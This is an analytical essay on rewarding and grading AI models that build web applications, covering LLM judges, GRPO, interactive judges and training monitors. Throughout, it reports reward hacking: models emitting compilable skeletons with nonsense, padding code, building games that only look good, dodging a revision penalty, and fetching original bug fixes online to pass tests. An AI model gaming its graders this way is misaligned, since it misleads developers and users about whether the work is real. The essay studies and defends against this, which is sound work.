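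The judge that the Qwen team built for whole repositories shows the same trade-off. With Qwen 3.7 Plus as the judge, the 220 builds that scored at least 7 passed 55% of the hidden tests on average. Raising the threshold to 9 increased the average to 68% but left only 52 builds.

The team also tested whether this kind of filtering improves a model. A strong in-house model built complete projects from specifications, and simple rules removed empty or crashed attempts, leaving 19,050. The same model then graded the rest, and the team kept those that scored at least 8. They trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 Turbo, on different selections of these attempts and tested it without network access so that it couldn't download the original projects. It scored 11.41 before training.

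| Training data | Attempts | 150 steps | 300 steps | About 450 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9,139 | 20.29 | 21.22 | 21.61 | – |
| Selected by the judge | 9,139 | 19.58 | 22.43 | 23.52 | – |
| Everything | 19,050 | 20.78 | 23.14 | 21.15 | 24.75 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the stronger model, since training on a random selection of its outputs added ten points. Selecting them with the judge added another 1.9, which is about the size of the swings within a single run. The model trained on all the outputs, for example, lost two points between steps 300 and 450 and then gained 3.6. It had the best final score, though it used twice the data and more steps. Selecting with the judge seems to have produced more improvement from the same amount of data, but this is weak evidence that it made the model better than more unfiltered data would have.

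A common variant keeps only the highest-scoring attempt at each task. This helps if the grader's top scores are deserved. Suppose one village hall site in five has a fake confirmation that always earns the top score. Choosing attempts at random would make 20% of the training examples fakes. Choosing the highest-scoring of four attempts raises that to 59%, because $1 - 0.8^4 = 0.59$, and choosing the highest-scoring of 16 raises it to 97%.

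### Reinforcement learning on the score

In reinforcement learning, the low-scoring attempts also change the model. Several of the systems described below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model makes a group of attempts at one request and the training procedure compares each attempt with the rest of the group. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, give the standard form:

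$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward for attempt $k$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The result, $A_k$, is the attempt's advantage. Training makes the model more likely to write that code again if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

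Suppose a model builds four village hall sites. Site A works, B shows a confirmation without saving the booking, C loses its bookings on reload, and D doesn't start. The table shows what five different graders would teach the model:

| Grader | Scores for A, B, C, D | Advantages for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 9, 6, 5, 0 | 1.23, 0.31, 0, -1.54 |
| Accurate but halves every score | 4.5, 3, 2.5, 0 | 1.23, 0.31, 0, -1.54 |
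| Fooled by the fake confirmation | 7, 10, 5, 0 | 0.41, 1.24, -0.14, -1.51 |
| Gives every site 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Gives nearly equal scores | 2.1, 2, 2, 1.9 | 1.41, 0, 0, -1.41 |

Harsh grading alone does no damage, because halving every score leaves the advantages unchanged. The order of the scores matters a great deal, however. The fooled grader still gives the working site a 7, but it scores the fake higher, so training pushes the model most strongly towards the fake.

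The last two rows show why the scores also need some spread, and why that spread has to come from real differences between the builds. The fourth grader gives every site the same score, so the model learns nothing from it. With GRPO, nearly equal scores can be worse. Dividing by a tiny $\sigma$ makes a difference of 0.1 count as much as a large one, and if that difference is only noise in the judge, the model learns something random.

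Rewards also need to rank builds that fail completely. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* trained a website builder against a reward model that had learned from pairs of working sites, so its scores for sites that failed to build would have been unreliable. The researchers set those rewards by hand: -5 if the agent submitted no build, -4.5 if the build failed, -4 if the environment crashed and -3.5 if the page didn't render. The website builder can then learn which failures are worse, even from a group with no working site.

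### The Qwen interactive judge

For web pages, the Qwen team wanted a judge that uses the page, but considered a full browser agent too expensive for training and too prone to errors that build up from step to step. Their interactive judge plans all its actions at once:

1. A program opens the page and records its accessibility tree (the structured list of headings, buttons and fields that screen readers use), the state of the browser and the keys the page responds to. The system also writes a checklist for the request, divided into critical items and details.
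2. A model reads the request and the page information, then writes the complete list of actions in one pass. It can use only a fixed set of operations, such as clicking, scrolling, filling in a form, hovering, pressing a key or opening another page.
3. Playwright carries out the list in a real browser. It records the screen, changes in the page's structure and any messages in the browser's console, where errors appear.
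4. A judge model receives frames from the recording, the source code and the checklist, and scores the page.

For the village hall, the list might be to click Saturday at ten, enter Anna's name, click Book, reload the page and click the same slot again. A browser agent would call a model before each action, while the interactive judge plans them all in one call.

The disadvantage is that the plan can't adapt to what happens. If the site opens on a sign-in form, the calendar isn't in the accessibility tree yet, and the planner has to guess what its buttons will be called. A wrong guess can make a working site look broken. Ratings rose by about 15 points for both models the team tested when the planner could see the checklist, presumably because better-aimed actions reached features that the original plans had missed.

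The team then used three judges as rewards in reinforcement learning. Two were static, labelled "visual" and "hybrid", and one was interactive. Under the static judges, the model wrote longer and longer CSS and JavaScript, the code for a page's styling and behaviour, and this raised its score. Under the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and the test score ended higher.

The team tells its rubric-based static judge that it can verify dynamic behaviour only through the code, which may explain why padding can work. On the village hall site, a long function that appears to refuse overlapping bookings would look like evidence that the site refuses them, even if nothing calls the function. The team says the interactive judge resists padding because its reward is based on how the app behaves when it runs, not on the source. That can't be the full explanation, because the interactive judge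 also reads the source. The recording probably helps by giving it evidence that can contradict the code.

The comparison behind the higher test score is fair only if the same grader scored all three models and none of them had trained against it. The team's description doesn't make clear whether these conditions were met.

The clearest result comes from rejection sampling. The team took an unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Plus, had it make four attempts at each task, and used the interactive judge to select attempts for fine-tuning:

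| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human evaluation of web pages | 78 | 84 |
| QwenWebBench, an automated benchmark | 1509 | 1545 |

The six-point gain on human evaluation is more convincing than the 36-point gain on QwenWebBench, because the interactive judge also supplies QwenWebBench's ratings and the model may partly have learned that judge's preferences. A 36-point gain means that the new version would win about 55% of comparisons with the old one. The experiment also has no control model fine-tuned on randomly selected attempts. In the repository experiment, random selection accounted for most of the gain, but a stronger model had written those examples. Here the model apparently imitated its own attempts, so random selection should have helped much less.

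The team also measured how much the ratings vary. Scoring the same recordings of Claude Opus 4.7's pages five times gave a standard deviation of 8.5 rating points. Planning and carrying out new actions before each scoring gave only 5.0, although this should vary at least as much because it includes the scoring noise. Five runs are evidently too few to measure the variation precisely. The range never exceeded 30.4 points, which is small enough to separate models of clearly different strength on 300 tasks. But reinforcement learning uses the score of each page, which is much noisier than these averages over 300 pages.

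### Blank pages that compile

Yang and colleagues trained small models, mainly Qwen2.5-3B, to write single-page React applications, and wanted to know how little compute a reward could use. In one run they used only a compiler, which translates the code into a form that a browser can run, and a linter, which flags suspicious code, because both need almost no compute.

The share of the model's applications that compiled rose to about 74%, but a vision model's ratings of their quality stagnated. The model had learned to write a short skeleton that compiled and fill the rest with nonsense. Asked to build a crop rotation planner, it wrote a heading and two labelled input fields, followed by repeated, meaningless words. The code got full marks because it compiled, but the browser showed a blank page.

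Adding a model judge that reads the code fixed this, because it also checks whether the code does what the user wanted. Yang and colleagues closed another loophole in advance by giving a negative score to any answer in plain HTML, to keep the model from avoiding React.

Adding a screenshot judge improved the results further but could also destabilise training. In one version, the judge saw the screenshot and the code together, scored the page and named up to three lines to blame. The share of applications that compiled later fell 23.6 percentage points from its peak. It fell only 2.0 points when the judge scored the screenshot alone and then named the lines in a separate call. These runs used one random seed per setup. The models had 3 to 4 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

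### Games that only look good

*CogEvol* (2026) reports a similar problem with interactive pages. The reward came entirely from still pictures of the page, and the model's games got worse during training. More data didn't help. The model had learned to make games that opened with an attractive screen but didn't work when someone tried to play them.

The researchers added a probe that tries to interact with each page and a gate that fails pages with serious faults. They then trained again from the same starting model with the same data and schedule, changing only the reward. They also used the improved judge to rescore a 27-billion-parameter model trained on the old reward. Its score on games had dropped 9.7 points under the old judge, but dropped 36 points, to 18.8, under the new one. On other pages, the old reward had produced the same 3.2-point gain as the new one.

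When the researchers measured the result with the same judge that had supplied the reward, most of the damage did not show up in the scores. A developer who saw a 9.7-point fall in one category and gains elsewhere might well have released the model.

### A render check, a length limit and a penalty that backfired

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReLook*, built two safeguards into the reward from the start. Their model writes a page, can request feedback from a vision model, and then revises its work. The vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scores each version from three screenshots, taken when the page loads and one and two seconds later. The reward is

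$$R = V \times \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{14{,}000 - n}{2{,}000}\right)\right)$$

where $V$ is the visual score and $n$ is the length of the output in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If any screenshot is invalid, for example because the page didn't render, $V$ is zero. Up to 12,000 tokens, length has no effect. At 13,000 tokens the reward is halved, and from 14,000 it is zero.

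Scoring every invalid page zero could leave the model without guidance at first, when only about 40% of its pages rendered. But with groups of eight, fewer than 2% of groups would contain only failures if each attempt had the same 40% chance of rendering. The share of valid pages rose to about 80% during training.

On 300 tasks from ArtifactsBench, the original Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.59. Training on the visual score raised this to 24.89, the render check to 25.84, and a rule about revisions to 27.88. Li and colleagues added the rule because the model's revisions sometimes made pages worse. They first tried penalizing this, but the model avoided the penalty by revising less often. The rule instead accepts a revision only if it scores higher than the best version so far, and allows up to ten new attempts.

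The new rule guarantees rising scores but not better pages. Suppose all ten revisions are exactly as good as the original and the judge's scores vary at random, without ties. The original then has a one in eleven chance of scoring highest, so the rule accepts a revision 91% of the time. Scoring each accepted revision a second time would catch many of these false improvements.

The three screenshots are also taken without clicking anything, so a dead button doesn't lower the reward. On a separate set of front-end tasks with unit tests, training with the visual reward alone lowered the Qwen model's pass rate from 65.0% to 63.3% but raised a Llama model's from 57.5% to 61.8%. It is unclear whether the output that looked better also worked better.

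### Similarity scores that stop improving

When a model has a picture to copy, a developer can use a similarity score as the reward. *Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this on charts, tables and vector drawings that a model has to reproduce as code or markup, but not on web applications.

One reward compared images using DINO, an image-embedding model like CLIP. Another, TEDS, compared a table's structure and text with those of the correct version. Both can miss important errors. For example, one chart scored above 0.99 with DINO despite errors in its colour bar, bubble positions and vertical axis.

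During training, both similarity rewards rose quickly and then levelled off. This alone doesn't prove that the model was exploiting them, since a curve also flattens when a model has learned all it can. The scores on separate benchmarks are better evidence:

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | DINO reward | TEDS reward | Visual-ERM reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 69.6 | 76.1 | – | 78.0 |
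| Tables | 76.8 | 65.3 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| Vector drawings | 87.9 | 86.3 | – | 91.6 |

The vector drawings row uses a different starting model. Image similarity was a useful reward for charts but very harmful for tables, where small differences in text change the meaning. The TEDS reward barely improved even the TEDS scores on the benchmarks, which rose from 78.9 to 79.2 and from 72.7 to 73.0.

The Visual-ERM reward comes from a model that Liu and colleagues trained on about 340,000 pairs of images. The model lists each difference between the original and the copy, with a severity from 1 to 3, and the reward falls as the total severity rises. They argue that the approach should also work for user interfaces, because the same kinds of errors in layout, text and colour occur in them. This is plausible for copying a design, but the approach can't help with a village hall site that has no design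 to copy, or detect that the Book button does nothing.

### Running the application

*CogEvol* gives the clearest evidence for grading an application by running it instead of reading its code or looking at it, because its two training runs differed only in the reward. The Qwen comparison of three judges supports the same conclusion.

The design of the check still matters, because a probe that clicks and looks for any change on the page would reward the wrong village hall site. When Ben tries to book Anna's slot, the calendar changes only if the site wrongly accepts him. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rubric that compares the page before and after an action and gives a score from 0 to 100. A refusal can score 90 or more if the page makes it understandable, while a valid action that produces no understandable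 response scores at most 39. The rubric also records whether the click missed its target, the application failed to respond or the rules forbade the action, so a developer can separate the grader's mistakes from the builder's.

Running the app doesn't catch every fake. A site that tells everyone "This slot is taken" would do well on the test with Ben, and a false "Your booking is confirmed" message looks convincing in a recording. The judge has to reload the page and test with a second user, as in the checks for faked features. Otherwise training will favour fakes that the judge's actions don't expose.

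### Combining several graders

*WebUIProof* (2026) describes a reward with three parts added together: a vision model's score for screenshots, the share of interaction tests passed, and bonuses or penalties for common faults. The researchers found that training on interaction tests alone tended to produce minimal interfaces that worked, while training on visual scores alone improved appearance without guaranteeing correct behaviour. The combination gave the most balanced results.

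The way the scores are combined also affects what the model learns. Suppose one village hall site scores 0.9 for looks and 0.1 for behaviour, and another scores 0.4 and 0.6. Both average 0.5, so training on the average doesn't favour the one that works better. Multiplying the scores gives 0.09 and 0.24, which favours the second. Multiplication makes it hard for a beautiful page to make up for a broken feature, but, like the gates in a rubric, it gives almost no reward for early attempts that fail on one part.

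Adding graders can also add noise, as Yang and colleagues found with their screenshot judge. A new grader is most useful when it checks something the others can't. Two judges that read the same code would probably reward the same padding.

### Keeping some human judgments out of training

People can't score every attempt, but they can compare the model before and after training on a sample of tasks. Li and colleagues had five people run and compare pages from their trained model and the original on 100 tasks, without knowing which model had made each page. The trained model was better on 50, equal on 30 and worse on 20. Leaving out ties, it won 71% of the time, a margin too large to attribute to chance. The comparison tests the whole system, so it doesn't show whether the render check or the length limit made the difference.

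Evaluating with a different model judge is a cheaper substitute. Li and colleagues trained against a Qwen judge and evaluated with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yang and colleagues trained with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and evaluated with Claude Opus 4.6, which is a weaker separation because the same company made both. Different models often make the same mistakes, so even a judge from another company can have the flaw that the trained model has learned to exploit.

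The Qwen team also trained a model directly on users' reactions. It collected about 125,000 coding sessions from engineers at its company and had a model label each user message as positive, negative or neutral about the agent's work. A model trained with these labels to favour praised behaviour and avoid criticised behaviour scored 28.1% on one private benchmark, compared with 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, which ignored the labels. But the labels reflect only what users notice at the time, so they could miss a double booking that the hall's secretary discovers only when two groups arrive.

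### Revising the grader during training

The Qwen team's best evidence for changing a grader during training comes from bug fixing, not application builds. Its models sometimes passed the tests by finding the original repair online. The 4.3% of attempts that found the repair this way passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

The team added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including its commands, network requests and edits, and lowers the reward when it finds a suspicious pattern. After each stretch of training, an agent reviewed new attempts, especially those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team added any recurring shortcut to the list of patterns before training continued. These are the averages over three benchmarks:

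| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a suspicious pattern | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a suspicious pattern | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor scored almost eight points higher on the tests than the model trained with it. Late in training, the unmonitored model's pass rate stayed high while its share of clean passes fell sharply.

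One weakness is that the same monitor both penalizes shortcuts and measures them, so a model that learned shortcuts outside the monitor's list would also get a good clean score. Having people review a random sample of the supposedly clean passes would show how often this happens.

### Does every fixed grader eventually fail?

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward can remain effective as models become more capable, so graders must develop alongside them. It argues that any grader only approximates what people want, and that training rewards a model for finding the gaps. The Qwen team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as intended. The theorem doesn't settle the practical question, because a grader only has to catch the faults that a particular model actually produces.

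The experiments support a narrower claim, that graders with a clear blind spot can fail within a single training run. The compiler couldn't detect a blank page, the screenshot judge couldn't detect a broken game, and the bug-fixing tests couldn't detect where a repair came from. A better grader helped in each case.

None of the experiments tests whether a good grader must keep changing. The monitor run wasn't compared with a run whose monitor used a fixed list of patterns, so we can't separate the benefit of having a monitor from the benefit of updating it. The interactive judge apparently stayed the same throughout its training run, and neither its scores nor the length of the code declined. The judge might have failed with a longer run or a stronger model, but the published results don't show this.

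A grader only has to stay reliable until the end of one training run, and regular human checks can show when to stop. If the developer revises the grader during the run, scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable unless they regrade the earlier builds.

The claim is still useful for planning, because wrongly trusting an old grader can do a lot of harm and checking it takes modest effort. A direct test would train the same model twice for a long time, once with a fixed grader and once with a regularly revised one. People would then use the resulting applications without knowing which grader was used for each. For the village hall booking application, they would need to try booking the same slot twice.
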